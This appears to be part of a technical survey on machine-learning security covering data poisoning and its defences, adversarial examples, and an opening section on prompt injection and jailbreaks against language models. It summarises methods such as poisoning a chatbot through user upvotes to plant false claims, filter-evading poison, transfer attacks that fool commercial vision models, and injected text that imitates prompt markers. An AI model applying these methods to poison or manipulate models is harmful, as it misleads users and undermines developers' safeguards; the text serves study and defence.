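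Users may be able to do something similar with far less access. In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a single attacker used only prompts and the buttons for rating answers. The attacker wrote prompts that sometimes made the model produce a false claim, then upvoted the answers that contained it and downvoted the others. After training on these votes, the model was more likely to make the claim to other users. The method planted invented facts and false financial news, and it made the model write less secure code. Hillel and colleagues conclude that preference training can change a model's factual knowledge as well as its style. The attack works only if the developer trains on users' votes without screening out the attacker's.

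#### Limiting the effect of flips

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a defence that removes the comparisons where a flipped label would matter most, without trying to find which labels were flipped. A flip matters most when the two answers have very different features, so the developer ranks all comparisons by this difference and removes the top K, where K is the largest number of flips they expect. The ranking is the same whichever answer was marked as better, so an attacker cannot change it by flipping labels. A softer version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight.

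For log-linear models, Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far any K flips can move the trained model from one trained on clean data. The limit includes the damage from the defence, which discards honest comparisons between very different answers along with any flipped ones. In tests on three preference datasets, the defence helped most when the attacker had concentrated on flipping the comparisons with the largest effect. They also ran preliminary tests on small models that are not log-linear, but the proof does not cover the large neural networks behind chatbots.

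## Detecting poisoned data and limiting its effect

Developers can look for poisoned examples and remove them, or they can train in a way that limits how much a few examples can change the model. Researchers designed most of these defences against availability attacks or backdoors and only later tried some of them on subgroup poisoning:

| Defence | Designed against | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| TRIM: refits the model without high-loss examples | Poisoning of linear regression | Tests on regression and on subgroup label flipping |
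| SEVER: removes examples that dominate the gradients | Availability poisoning | Tests on regression, spam filtering and subgroup label flipping |
| Activation clustering: splits each class in two and looks for a suspicious half | Backdoors | Tests on backdoors and on subgroup label flipping |
| Randomised smoothing: votes over randomly flipped labels | Label flipping | Proof |
| Partition voting: votes among models trained on separate data | Any change to a limited number of examples | Proof, and tests on backdoors in language models |
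| Robust averaging: discounts unusual updates | Malicious clients in federated learning | Tests on malicious updates, label flipping and bias |
| Differential privacy: limits and blurs each example's influence | Leaks about individual training records | Proof for small numbers of poisoned examples |

### Filtering by loss or gradient

Poisoned examples often disagree with the rest of the data, so the model has a high loss on them. TRIM, a defence proposed in *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), uses this to protect linear regression. If the defender has N examples and believes that n of them are clean, TRIM works as follows:

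1. Fit the model to n random examples.
2. Compute the loss on all N examples and keep the n with the lowest loss.
3. Refit the model to those n.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling.

In the same paper, an attack with 20% poisoned data caused a model that sets doses of the blood thinner warfarin to change the dose by 139% or more for half of the patients. When TRIM cleaned the data, the error in most experiments was less than 1% above that of a model trained on clean data.

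The paper also proves a limit on the damage. Let r be the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. The best solution to TRIM's problem fits at least a fraction 1 − r of the clean examples, with an average error at most 1/(1 − r) times the clean model's loss. But TRIM does not always find the best solution. And when r = 0.2, the error can be up to 1.25 times the clean model's loss, and the guarantee leaves out up to a fifth of the clean examples, which could include an entire subgroup.

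TRIM also needs an estimate of how much poison to expect. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tried estimates from 0% to 10% and found that the result depends heavily on the estimate's accuracy. If the estimate is too low, poison stays in the data, and if it is too high, TRIM removes useful examples.

SEVER, from Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, examines gradients instead of losses. Training ends where the gradients of all the examples roughly cancel out. A few poisoned examples can shift that balance only if their gradients are large and point in similar directions. The defender looks for this pattern:

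1. Train the model as usual.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of each example and subtract the average gradient ḡ.
3. Find the direction v in which these differences vary most.
4. Give each example the score ((gᵢ − ḡ) · v)².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, retrain, and repeat.

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER on Enron emails, using an SVM that misclassified 3% of emails when trained on clean data. With 1% poison, the worst attack raised the error to 7.3% under SEVER, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% under the alternatives they tried. With 3% poison, the worst attack raised the error under SEVER to 13.5%. The model classified some poisoned emails correctly at first, so their gradients were zero and SEVER missed them. They stood out only after SEVER had removed other poison. A third round of filtering lowered the error to 7.4% or less for all six attacks that caused this problem.

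### Poison built to pass filters

The spam attacks in that test came from Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. They considered five filters, each of which discards the 5% of each class that looks most unusual by one measure:

- distance from the centre of the class
- distance from that centre along the line between the two class centres
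- training loss
- distance from the few directions that explain most of the variation in the data
- distance from the fifth-nearest neighbour

None of the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past these filters. Their own attacks did, partly because they put many poisoned examples in almost the same place. Each poisoned example is then close to its neighbours, unlike a single odd example. Koh and colleagues also proved that against a two-class SVM, an attack using only two distinct poisoned examples, each repeated many times, can be as effective as one using more.

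Two of the three attacks also choose the harmful model in advance. The attacker looks for decoy weights that give a high test error but still fit the clean data fairly well, then searches for poison that makes training settle near those weights. Because the attacker knows roughly what the resulting model will be, they can require the poison to have a low loss under it. They can also keep the poison close enough to the class centres to pass the distance filters.

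With 3% poisoned data, the SVM's error rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on IMDB reviews, whichever of the five filters the defender used. One of the attacks took 27 seconds to reach 17% error on the emails, while a method based on influence functions took almost five hours. When the attack didn't use decoy weights, the loss filter held the error to 10%.

These attackers knew the clean training data, the test set and the victim's training procedure, and every victim was a linear classifier. Some datasets were also hard to attack. The influence-function attack had hardly any effect on images of the digits 1 and 7, which agrees with an earlier proof that the two distance-from-centre filters protect that dataset against small amounts of poisoned data.

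SEVER did better against the same family of attacks, and Diakonikolas and colleagues reported results for the versions that harmed it most. But Koh and colleagues had built the attacks to pass other filters, so an attacker who designed poison to have a low SEVER score might do more damage.

### Clustering a network's activations

Activation clustering, from Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, looks for backdoor poison. Suppose an attacker puts stickers on stop signs and labels them as speed limits. The trained network gives them the same label as real speed-limit signs but relies on different features to do so. Its representations of the two kinds of sign, also called activations, should therefore differ. The defender:

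1. Trains a network on the suspect data.
2. Records the activations of the last hidden layer for every training example.
3. Takes one class at a time and compresses each example's activations to ten numbers.
4. Splits the class into two clusters with k-means.
5. Decides whether either cluster is poison.

Chen and colleagues got the best results for step 5 by training a new network without the suspect cluster and using it to classify that cluster. If the new network assigns more of the examples to another class than to their given label, the cluster is probably poison.

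The method separated backdoor poison from clean data almost perfectly on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, where 10% to 33% of a class was poisoned. It also worked when a class mixed several kinds of object, such as the digits 7, 8 and 9. However, k-means always produces two clusters, even in a clean class. Clean classes usually split into roughly equal halves, so the defender can lose a large part of the data through a mistake in step 5.

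### Tests on subgroup poisoning

Jagielski and colleagues tried these filters on their own label-flipping attacks. They gave TRIM and SEVER the exact number of poisoned examples, which a real defender would not know. The table shows target damage, in percentage points, for four of the worst-hit clusters in the UTKFace face data, with the small model and α = 2:

| Cluster | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
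|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| 2 | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 24 | 26 | 18 |

TRIM eliminated the damage in one cluster and had no effect in another. SEVER's results varied less between clusters, but it never removed more than about two thirds of the damage at this rate. Averaged over the four clusters, TRIM reduced the damage from 33 points to 12 and SEVER to 18. At α = 1, the average damage was 9 points with SEVER, 14 with TRIM and 19 without a defence. Both filters help on average, but a defender cannot tell which subgroups they have failed to protect. On IMDB reviews, TRIM had no effect on the small model and reduced the damage to the large one by only about 8%.

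Jagielski and colleagues use an artificial dataset with three subgroups of 20 examples each to show how TRIM can fail. They added 30 poisoned examples to one subgroup, so that its false labels outnumbered its true ones. The model learned the false labels, so the real examples had higher loss than the poisoned ones. TRIM then removed the real examples, which made the attack worse. The impossibility theorem for learners that follow the local majority is based on the same difficulty.

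They also tested activation clustering and a second backdoor filter, spectral signatures, which removes examples whose representations lie furthest along the main direction of variation. Each row covers the single worst-hit cluster:

| Data and filter | Poison found | Training data removed | Target damage before | Target damage after | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 | 18.8 | 3.8 |
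| UTKFace, spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 | 29.0 | 1.5 |
| IMDB, activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 | 47.7 | 1.3 |
| IMDB, spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 | 51.7 | 0.6 |

On UTKFace, activation clustering found all the poison but removed about 1,800 images to catch a few dozen poisoned ones. Jagielski and colleagues think losing so much clean data harmed the model enough to cancel the benefit of removing the poison. On IMDB, spectral signatures removed 15% of the data and found 13.3% of the poison, no better than removing reviews at random. The small changes in target damage on UTKFace may be due to chance because each cluster has so few test images.

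### Checking where data came from

Provenance checks verify who supplied an example and whether anyone has changed it since. A developer can store a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. This protects against an attacker who buys an expired domain and replaces the images on it, because the new files will not match the recorded hashes. It does not help if the file was poisoned before it was hashed, as with a Wikipedia page edited just before a snapshot. Signed records of who assigned each label can help trace an insider who flips labels, but they cannot show that an authorised annotator was honest.

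Records of where data came from also let a developer test a whole source at once, by retraining the model without that source's data and checking whether it improves. Baracaldo and colleagues proposed a defence based on provenance in 2017. Chen and colleagues object that it requires too much retraining for deep networks, and that a defender who does not have the trigger cannot measure a backdoor's effect on performance. The second objection does not apply to subgroup attacks, although removing the poisoned data may improve performance only on the affected subgroup.

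### Certificates from random label flips

A certificate is a proof that a particular prediction cannot change if the attacker alters no more than a stated amount of training data. It holds even if the attacker knows the defence. Randomised smoothing provides certificates against label flipping by adding random label flips to the training data.

Take a dataset with two classes. The defender flips each label with probability q, trains a model and records its prediction for one input. They repeat this many times and use the more common answer. If an attacker has changed r labels beforehand, any particular set of noisy labels becomes at most ((1 − q)/q)^r times as likely as it was. An answer that used to appear with probability p can therefore appear with probability at most

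p × ((1 − q)/q)^r

The winner cannot change as long as this bound stays below one half for the losing answer. With q = 0.4, each flip multiplies the bound by 1.5. If the losing answer appears in 0.1% of runs, 15 flips raise the bound to 44% and 16 raise it to 66%, so the certificate covers 15 flips. Moving q closer to one half would cover more flips but leave less information in the labels.

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) introduced this approach with a more refined bound. Training thousands of models would take too long, so its method uses linear classifiers, for which the defender can calculate the average result directly. The method greatly reduced accuracy. According to Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, it classified fewer than 60% of handwritten digits correctly, and for most test images it did not certify a correct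 answer against 200 flipped labels.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

Levine and Feizi proposed splitting the training set into parts that share no examples, training one model on each part, and taking a vote over the models' predictions. A hash of each example determines its part, so an attacker cannot change which part a clean example goes into. Adding or removing one example affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

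Suppose 250 models vote on an image, with 150 votes for "cat", 60 for "dog" and 40 for other classes. The attacker gains most by turning cat votes into dog votes. After 44 changes, "cat" still leads by 106 to 104. A 45th change produces a tie at 105, which a fixed rule resolves. Altering 44 parts of the training data therefore cannot change the winner, however the attacker designs the poison.

Editing an existing image counts as two changes, because the edited version may belong to a different part. The same 44 changes therefore cover 22 edited images. A label flip counts as one change if the hash ignores labels.

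Using this method, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images against the addition or removal of nine training images. For handwritten digits, the number was over 500. If the attacker can change only labels, every model can first learn useful features from all the images without their labels. This raised the CIFAR-10 number to over 300 changed labels.

The guarantee holds whatever the attacker's goal. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it also covers backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect on models trained without poison. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthened the certificates by splitting the data more finely and using each example to train several models.

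#### Why small subgroups gain little

Suppose that the training set has 25,000 examples, 100 in each of the 250 parts, and that a subgroup has 100 members. Each part then contains 0.4 members of the subgroup on average. If the hash spreads them at random, about 167 models train on no members, 67 on exactly one, and 16 on two or more.

If the subgroup follows the same pattern as everyone else, the models can classify its members from other examples, and the certificate may be strong. If the subgroup is an exception to that pattern, about two thirds of the models were trained without any examples of the exception and will probably vote for the wrong answer even without an attack. The certificate may then guarantee that this wrong answer stays the same.

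The attack is also too large for the certificate. A vote of 150 to 60 can withstand 44 poisoned examples, and a subpopulation attack with α = 1 would add 100 here. Splitting the data into fewer, larger parts would give each model more members of the subgroup, but the attacker would then have fewer votes to overturn.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that no defence can avoid this trade-off. It conjectures that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to predict an input correctly, a training set of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. Partition voting comes within a constant factor of that limit if its models learn from as little data as possible. Suppose a learner must see five members of the subgroup to classify it correctly. Members make up 0.4% of the 25,000 training examples, so the learner needs about 1,250 examples, and N/n is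 25,000/1,250 = 20. This equals the subgroup's size divided by five, so collecting more data about everyone else would not raise it.

### Certified results from 2025 and 2026

The partition certificate assumes that flipping a single label can change any model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many flips each model can withstand. If ten models vote 7 to 3, the older certificate covers at most two flips. If changing any model's vote takes at least 30 flips, an attacker needs at least 60 to produce even a tie.

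This calculation was impractical until recently. Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that an exact method from 2025 could handle only a few hundred training examples, and that another method from the same year gave very loose bounds. Their own method is fast enough for CIFAR-10. With ten models, it certified a median of 219 flips among correctly classified test images, compared with 173 for 1,000 models of the same type. On handwritten digits, 12 models reached 356 flips, compared with 82 for 1,200 models.

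Levine and Feizi had already certified a higher median on CIFAR-10, over 300 label flips, with a different kind of model. But the new method, which trains a single network on all the data, still certified some correct predictions at up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, whereas Levine and Feizi's certificates ended at 500. The new certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks, which real networks approximate more closely as they get wider. The method also takes its image features from a separate network and assumes that nobody has tampered with the images.

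Language models present another difficulty because an attacker who changes one word also changes the context for every later word. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, distinguish between stability, which guarantees that the output stays the same, and validity, which guarantees only that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output.

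It is easier to guarantee validity, meaning that an attacker can't make the model output a harmful token, than to guarantee that the output won't change at all. Suppose 100 models vote on the next token, with 50 votes for the first choice, 30 for the second, 10 for a harmful token and 10 for others. An attacker who switches 11 votes from the first choice to the second makes the second win by 41 to 39. To make the harmful token win, the attacker must change at least 20 votes.

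Ghitu and Wicker certified the validity of an AI agent's tool calls, such as instructions to another program, against changes to up to 0.5% of the dataset. For models trained on preferences, they certified stability over eight tokens. In separate tests of actual backdoor attacks, voting among models cut the success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. The method adds little computation to training, but it must run many models for every answer. Training only part of each model makes this faster but weakens the guarantees.

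### Robust averaging and differential privacy

In federated learning, robust averaging rules such as Krum, Multi-Krum and the median are best suited to defending against a small number of attackers who send extreme updates. In the tests described earlier, Multi-Krum stopped crude attacks from a few participants with little loss of accuracy, but it failed to stop subtler attacks.

Such rules can also discard what honest minorities contribute. Suppose nine hospitals train a shared model. For one weight, seven of them send updates close to 0, and two children's hospitals send 0.9. The average is 0.2 and the median is about 0. Using the median would have blocked two attackers, but here it prevents the model from learning about children. The server cannot distinguish the two cases from these numbers alone. With FLTrust, it can distinguish them using its own clean data, but only if those data include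 children. Fairis gives more weight to clients whose models treat groups equally, which is a different criterion from how typical their updates are.

Differential privacy limits the influence of every training example, poisoned or clean. Its original purpose is to stop anyone from working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. A training method is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. Adding k poisoned examples can therefore multiply it by at most e^(kε). With ε = 0.1, ten poisoned examples can raise a 1% risk of some failure to at most 2.7%. With 100 poisoned examples, the factor is about 22,000, so the upper bound on that risk exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

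To train neural networks with differential privacy, developers usually shorten any example's gradient that is longer than a limit C, add up the gradients in a batch, and add random noise of size σC in each direction. This method provides a slightly weaker form of the privacy guarantee. Shortening gradients and adding noise both lower accuracy, especially for small groups. In a batch of 250 examples, a subgroup that makes up 0.4% of the data has one member on average, and that member's gradient can be no longer than C. With σ = 1, the noise in any one direction is typically as large as the subgroup's entire contribution, while the other 249 examples can contribute up to 249C. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found that accuracy fell much more for underrepresented groups.

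In a subgroup attack, the gradient limit in differential privacy reduces the influence of poisoned examples and the subgroup's clean examples in the same way. If the attacker has added twice as many false labels as there are true ones, differential privacy does not correct that imbalance.

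## Small input changes that alter a prediction

An attacker who cannot access the training data can still attack a trained model through its inputs. To make an adversarial example, the attacker changes an input slightly so that the model makes a wrong prediction. In a photograph, the change may be too small for most people to notice.

### How small changes add up

A linear classifier computes a score from d inputs,

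s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

and predicts the positive class when s is above zero. Suppose an attacker wants to lower the score and may change each input by at most ε. The best they can do is to change every input by the full ε, downwards where its weight is positive and upwards where it is negative. The score then falls by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If a linear model's weights have an average size of 0.01 and each value can change by ε = 8/255, the score can shift by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. In logistic regression, where the score is the logarithm of the odds, this shift can lower a probability of 70% to 47% and reverse the prediction.

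Random noise of the same size barely changes the score because its effects mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01, moving each value up or down by ε at random typically shifts the score by only 0.017. The attacker's shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the shift from noise grows with the square root of that number.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed this explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They attacked a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, changing each pixel by a quarter of its range, and its error rose from 1.6% to 99%. They argued that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because designers make them behave almost linearly so that they are easy to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts this for deep networks, finding that a network's response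 is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The sum above shows how tiny changes can have a large effect, but it does not fully explain why deep networks fail.

### One-step and iterated attacks

Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the loss. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method, is

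x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

where the sign is +1 or −1 for each input. For logistic regression, this is the most damaging change possible. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so an attacker does better by taking smaller steps of size α and recomputing it each time:

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, x(t), y)) )

If a value has moved more than ε from the original, Π moves it back to that limit. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD). To get a particular wrong answer, the attacker lowers the loss for that answer instead.

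In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and reached almost the same loss each time. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

### What access the attacker needs

Both formulas require white-box access, because the attacker must know the weights to compute the gradient. In a white-box test by Mądry and colleagues, the one-step attack cut a digit classifier's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4% by changing each pixel by up to 30% of its range.

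Many services show users only the predicted label. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how query-based attacks work in this setting. The attacker first finds any change that alters the label, then uses repeated queries to find the smallest version of that change that still alters it. Next, the attacker reverses the change in one block of pixels at a time and keeps each reversal that brings the decision boundary closer.

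Finding a small change that alters a prediction can take thousands of queries to the model, but a surrogate model can supply a better starting point. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), this reduced the average number of queries for an ImageNet classifier from 10,522 to 2,350. Half of the images needed no more than 12 queries, so the other half must have averaged about 4,700. Some services try to detect such attacks by looking for clusters of nearly identical queries, but Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight, a defence of this kind, detected none of their attacks.

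A transfer attack needs no queries to the model under attack. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used public CLIP models, which give pictures and matching captions similar representations, to compute changes to photographs of ten celebrities. The changes made these models represent each photograph almost like one of another celebrity, and no pixel value changed by more than 8 on the 0–255 scale. Four commercial models, including Grok 4.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed to name the person pictured in 84% to 96% of the 90 tests and named the person the attacker had chosen in 22% to 54%.

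The picture contains no hidden instruction, so training a model to refuse harmful requests does not help. In another test, the attackers altered a picture of an acne drug that causes birth defects so that models would mistake it for a prenatal supplement. Five of six models described the drug in every trial as safe during pregnancy. This attack needed changes four times as large, because the models could otherwise read the text on the box.

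A physical attacker changes the object itself rather than a digital file, and the change has to work through a camera at different distances, angles and light levels. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial driving systems. Some succeeded every time against particular functions, but overall success was much lower than expected. One likely reason is that many commercial systems store a sign's location once they detect it, so one clear view could be enough to defeat an attack that hides the sign for only part of the car's approach.

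### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues formulate adversarial training, which also helped against unlearnable images, as another two-level problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ: L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where no value in δ exceeds ε. For each batch of images, the developer:

1. Runs the iterated attack on the current model.
2. Keeps the correct labels on the attacked images.
3. Updates the weights to lower the loss on those images.

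The CIFAR-10 experiments used seven attack steps, so each update took about eight gradient computations instead of one. The table shows the resulting network's accuracy. With ordinary training, the same design reached 95.2% on unaltered images.

| Attack on the adversarially trained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One step, white-box | 56.1% |
| 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |
| Seven steps, transferred from a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
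| Seven steps, transferred from an ordinarily trained network | 86.0% |

The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step attack and a large ε, the network adapted to that attack but still had no defence against PGD. The network also has to be large, because a decision boundary that stays some distance from every image is more complicated than one that only separates the classes. Their smallest networks predicted the same class for every image.

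### Randomised smoothing over inputs

A model that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one. Randomised smoothing can certify predictions against changed inputs as well as flipped labels. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and takes the model's most common answer.

Suppose this answer appears for a share p of all possible noisy copies. An attacker who moves the image by a distance r, the square root of the summed squared changes, moves all the noisy copies by the same distance. Most of the old and new copies still overlap if r is small compared with σ, so the share can fall no lower than

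Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The answer keeps its majority as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), the certified radius. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this result in 2019.

With pixel values between 0 and 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, the radius is 0.58. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.74, three times the radius. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, the certificate covers only about 2.7/255 per value. More noise allows a larger radius but obscures the image, which lowers accuracy. The defender also has to run the model many times for each prediction. As with certificates against poisoning, the guaranteed prediction may be wrong.

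### Robust accuracy and its cost

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model for each benchmark and the best ordinary model. The attacker may change each pixel value by the stated amount or, in the second row, change the image as a whole by a distance of 0.5.

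| Benchmark | Allowed change | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Distance 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The most robust models have error rates on ordinary images 4 to 21 percentage points higher than the best models available. Part of this gap comes from differences in architecture. When Bunzel compared models with identical architectures, the average gap was 4 to 14 points, depending on the benchmark.

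The newest model in the comparison dates from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a model by Bartoldson and colleagues as the most robust on CIFAR-10, while Bunzel lists one by Amini and colleagues. Robust accuracy on this benchmark has still risen well above its 2017 level of 45.8%, even though the current test is harder.

A perfect score on attacked images is not a sensible goal, because an attack can change an image so that it no longer matches its label. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), this happens to about a tenth of attacked CIFAR-10 images, so people classify only about 90% of them correctly. The paper estimates that matching human accuracy with the methods of the time would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

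### Defences that fell to adaptive attacks

Many defences looked strong only because their inventors had tested them against standard attacks rather than adaptive ones, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Single papers broke ten defences in 2017, eight in 2018, thirteen in 2020 and nine in 2022.

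A common cause is gradient masking. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value before the image reaches the network. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow even though adversarial examples still exist. An attacker who knows this can compute the gradient as if the rounding were absent. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of complementary attacks, to make tests more reliable, and the measured robustness of many models fell sharply. Bunzel's figures come from AutoAttack.

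Passing AutoAttack does not prove that a model is secure. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) reports systematic weaknesses that standard tests missed in both certified and uncertified defences. Finding such weaknesses may also take less human skill in future. The best AI agent that Carlini and colleagues tested in early 2025 broke 21% of 51 real implementations of defences, and models have improved greatly since.

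Attackers can overstate their results too. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) re-examined an attack that had apparently reduced one defence's robust accuracy to almost zero. The attack had changed some pixels by up to 20 times the allowed amount. When the attack was kept within the limit, the defence did worse than on standard tests but still gave some protection.

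### Unequal robustness between groups

Average robust accuracy can hide large differences between classes, just as average accuracy hides subgroup poisoning. *GF-Score* (2026) cites a 2021 finding by Benz and colleagues that robust accuracy after adversarial training can differ by more than 30 points between classes. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) says that ordinary accuracy also becomes more uneven, and lists differences in class difficulty among the proposed causes. If two classes look alike, keeping the decision boundary away from one may push it into the other. Developers can give weak classes more weight or adjust the strength of the training attack for each class.

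There is less evidence on demographic groups. *FairSAM* (2025) cites studies that found that some groups are easier to attack and that adversarially trained models are often more biased against minorities. Trying to correct bias can also make a model easier to attack. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* describes fairness methods that move the decision boundary closer to the training examples, so smaller input changes can alter a prediction.

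Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, found that adversarial training can instead help fairness under attack. Their attacks widened the statistical parity difference, and adversarial training removed 85.7% and 89.5% of that increase in the two cases they report. This is consistent with the earlier findings, because a model can start out less fair and still change less under attack. Also limiting the disparity during training reduced it by about another half, but the advantage in equal opportunity switched from one group to the other. They attacked numerical features, so the result may not carry over to photographs.

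#### Making a content filter sort people by group

An attacker can also exploit differences between groups without making a model fail at its own task. Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, used a classifier that detects sexual or violent images to sort faces by ethnicity, age or gender. They left its training data and weights alone and searched for a mask, a fixed set of changes to apply to every face:

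1. Create 32 random masks that divide the picture into rectangles and change the brightness, colour, compression or shape of each one.
2. Apply each mask to 400 faces from each of two groups and record the probabilities that the classifier returns.
3. Keep the masks that best push one group towards "unsafe" and the other towards "normal", then combine and alter them to produce new masks.
4. Repeat for up to 1,000 generations.

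The attacker then applies the best mask to a new face and treats the classifier's output as a group label. On 1,000 photographs held back from the search, three runs distinguished Black from white faces with 73%, 84% and 86% accuracy. Accuracy was only 64% to 66% for gender and for whether a person was over 25, compared with 50% for guessing.

Each search could take 26 million queries. That took about five hours on the researchers' own computer, but a commercial service would probably charge for the queries or limit them. Cerreta and Costa describe the attack as fully black-box, but the search also uses maps of the pixels that matter most to the classifier, and the method they cite for making these maps requires the model's gradients. An attacker with only query access would have to estimate the maps on a surrogate model.

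Cerreta and Costa attribute the result to biases that the classifier had already learned. For ethnicity, the explanation may be simpler, since a mask that changes brightness could push lighter and darker faces to opposite sides of the decision boundary. The same method also made a digit classifier distinguish the letters A and B with 96% accuracy, a task that involves no demographic bias. Cerreta and Costa also note that all 12 searches on ethnicity linked white faces with "unsafe". But their scoring formula assigns one answer to each group in advance, so the search would favour one pairing even if the classifier were unbiased.

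This attack belongs with adversarial examples, although its masks are coarse and visible. The paper's subtitle calls it a "backdoor attack", and the mask does resemble a trigger because the attacker chooses it and the behaviour appears only when it is present. But it does not fit the definition used here because, as Cerreta and Costa acknowledge, nobody planted that behaviour in the model. A defender who searched the training data or weights for signs of tampering would find none. Altering the images before classification does not help much either. In the paper's tests, slight shifts, blurring, recompression and brightness changes lowered accuracy by at most 2.1 points.

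## Instructions and false documents placed in a language model's input

A few ordinary sentences may be enough to manipulate a language model, whereas making an adversarial example requires computing a change to an image. The language model is vulnerable because it receives its instructions and the material it works on through the same input. Text that a model was only meant to summarise can change what it does, and a false document in a company's files can change the answers the company's AI assistant gives.

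### One stream of tokens

An application built on a language model joins several pieces of text before each answer. The first is usually the system prompt, in which the developer describes the assistant's job and its limits. The user's request follows, along with any emails, documents or web pages that the task requires. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining prompt injection* that nothing in that sequence sets the developer's instructions apart from the rest.

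Developers put markers between the parts of the input, but the markers are also tokens. A model learns in training to treat the text after each marker differently, and no separate mechanism enforces the difference. An attacker can therefore write text that imitates the markers.

Vassilev and colleagues compare this weakness to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent, because much of their usefulness comes from following instructions written in ordinary language.

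### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. In direct injection the user writes that text, and in indirect injection a third party plants it where the model will read it. A jailbreak is an attempt by a user to get output that the model's owner has restricted.

| Attack | Who supplies the text | Typical aim | Who is usually harmed |
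|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user | Reveal the system prompt or misuse a connected tool | The business that runs the application |
| Jailbreak | The user | Get help with something the model should refuse | People outside the conversation |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party, through a page, email or file | Make the assistant act against its user | The user |

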